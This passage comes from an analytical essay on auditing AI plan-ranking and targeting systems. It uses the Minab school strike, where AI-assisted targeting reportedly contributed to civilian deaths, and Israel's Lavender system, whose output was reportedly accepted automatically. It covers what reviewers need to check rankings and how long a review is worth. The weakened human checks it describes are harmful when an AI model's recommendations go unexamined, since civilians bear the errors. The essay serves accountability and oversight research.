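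On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor writes that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, but O'Connor says press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The outdated intelligence is the best-documented part of the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody added them to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used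 AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst had flagged the changes in 2019. The note went unseen, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange information.

Accounts of the AI's role conflict. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list, and argued that software comparing old and new images might have caught the error. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day as part of Maven, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,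 Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike.

The public accounts therefore don't establish what role any ranking played. Maven may have recommended the site because of the old database entry, moved it up a list that people had already approved, or only helped to plan the attack. In each case the site was misclassified before any weighing began, so different criterion weights would not have corrected the error. A reviewer who could see the date of the evidence might have asked for a newer photograph.

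It is also unclear whether Maven has made targeting better or worse in general. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or improved accuracy. But the rise in civilian deaths doesn't show that Maven caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking a target is more feasible than checking a whole plan, because an investigator can establish that a building was a school and when the database should have shown it.

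Better reviewers can't fix a pace of review that their commanders have chosen, and in two accounts of Israel's AI targeting systems, commanders set the standard of review. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that, after October 2023, Israel went from closely checking the output of its Lavender and Gospel systems to accepting much of it automatically. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each of Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

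### What a reviewer must receive

A careful reviewer can do very little with only a ranked list. To run the checks, the reviewer needs the following from the office or the supplier.

| What the reviewer needs | What it makes possible | In the flood case |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan's score on every criterion, before any rescaling | Finding dominated plans, break-even weights and rank shares | A: 9, 4, 6. B: 5, 8, 7. C: 6, 6, 5 |
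| Criterion weights, each with a named owner | Asking someone to defend the trade-off | Speed 0.5, head of the emergency office |
| Data weights, each with an owner and evidence | Comparing the weight with the source's past errors | Traffic model 0.8, no tests on flooded roads |
| Sources, with the dates the data describe | Spotting old, missing or copied data | Road survey from 2019 |
| Rejected plans and the reasons | Finding vetoes, throwaways and good plans the system dropped | Hill-road plan, dropped as too slow |
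| Model version, settings and full request | Repeating the result, and noticing when an update makes old tests useless | Version used that night, with the officials' exact wording |
| The ability to run changed cases | Testing the system's explanation and looking for influences nobody listed | Lower A's speed score to 7.7 and run it again |

The score table comes first because reviewers can do most of the arithmetic with it alone. The last item, access to test the system, is the hardest to get. A supplier may not want outsiders to probe its system, and a secret military network may have no spare copy to test. Without that access, a reviewer cannot tell whether changing a district's name would affect the ranking when a language model ranks plans directly.

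If the system has no explicit weights, the supplier can't fill in the second and third rows and should say so. The reviewer can then enter weights estimated from the system's choices and mark them as estimates. These weights still need an owner before the office relies on the ranking.

Existing rules cover parts of this list. The second row matches GAO's criticism of the Air Force for not documenting the reasons for its weights. International texts on military AI have focused on its users. Kahn and colleagues quote a political declaration, endorsed by nearly 60 countries by October 2024, that urges states to train personnel to understand what such systems can do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons asks for measures to detect and correct that bias. The cadets' results may indicate that training helps, but even a well-trained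 official can't calculate a break-even weight without a score table.

Good records don't establish who is responsible, either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability from accountability. Logs and data provenance allow people to reconstruct how a system reached an output, whereas accountability means that a particular person must answer for the consequences. A log might show that the traffic model's weight changed from 0.5 to 0.8 in March. If nobody had accepted responsibility for that weight, the office would know when it changed but have nobody who was required to explain why.

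### Advice to commanders

A 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use a decision-support system, train and formally qualify its operators, and keep recertifying the units that use it. It also recommends that they appoint an officer responsible for AI and record every incident and harm. None of these steps alone would give a reviewer the weights, but they would make it someone's job to ask for them.

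The flood office could follow the same advice on a small scale. It might approve the recommender for slow river floods but not for a dam failure, and suspend it whenever a major road opens or closes. To qualify, an official would review a set of rankings, some with planted faults such as a duplicated source or a six-year-old survey. The test needs to be fairly long, because an official who finds 14 of 20 planted faults (70%) could have a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The set should also include sound rankings, so that an official can't pass by rejecting everything.

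In Denzel (2026), *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan describes using language models to draft a campaign plan. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose. Each account worked until it had to cover a role it had made secondary, such as managing the alliance with Japan or keeping forces ready to fight. The planners eventually advised their commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one.

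Denzel therefore wants staffs to present AI-generated framings with an analysis of where each one fails, in a form that others can audit. For the flood, the staff might show that a plan built around speed fails people without cars, while one built around safety fails if the water arrives early. The chief would then see that choosing a plan means choosing which failure to risk, which the total scores of 6.9 and 6.3 don't show.

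This is one planner's experience, and Denzel doesn't compare these staffs with others that worked differently. It does fit the problem of hidden weights well, because Denzel finds that AI tends to produce balanced plans with evenly weighted objectives, which look fair but leave open which objectives should take priority when resources run short. Denzel would also object to relying too much on the table above, because no weighting scheme or review cycle can replace a commander's decision about what matters most. That is true of criterion weights, but a commander's judgement can't bring a stale road survey up to date.

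### Is the review worth the delay?

Offices and armies buy plan recommenders largely to save time, so a review that takes hours may cancel that saving. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, said in March that AI tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Probasco and colleagues mention General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander should decide with between 40% and 70% of the information, because waiting for additional information often makes the decision too late.

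Whether a review is worth its delay depends on how likely it is to change the decision, how much the change would gain, and what each hour costs:

longest worthwhile review = (chance of changing the plan × gain from the change) / cost of an hour's delay

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the review will show that the traffic model deserves a data weight of only 0.2. A's total would then fall to 5.4, and switching to B would gain 0.9 points, so the expected gain from the review is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 points. If each hour of delay lowers every plan's speed score by one point, every total falls by 0.5 per hour, and the review is worthwhile if it takes no more than 0.27 / 0.5 = 0.54 hours, or about 32 minutes. If the water is close and each hour lowers the speed scores by four points, the limit is about eight minutes. Both limits would be shorter if the review sometimes overturned a sound ranking.

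The office can do much of the work months before the river rises, including agreeing on criterion weights, measuring its sources' errors and testing the system for odd influences. On the night of the emergency, recalculating the totals takes seconds, and checking the dates of the sources takes a few minutes. While someone telephones the road agency, officials can call up the drivers and open the shelters that both plans need.

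Speed may also be less valuable than its buyers expect. By July, according to a report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. That judgment benefits from hindsight, and a fast first day may have had military value that the later stalemate hides. But planners who save several hours by using AI can spend one of them checking its work. Denzel argues that headquarters now lack the willingness to say no, rather than time.

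Sometimes there is no time to check the ranking. If the water has already reached the road, the chief has to act on the ranking or on their own judgement, and a reviewer who insists on a provenance record will only do harm. The office can still save the scores, weights, sources and model version automatically, so that someone can run the checks the next morning, before another flood.
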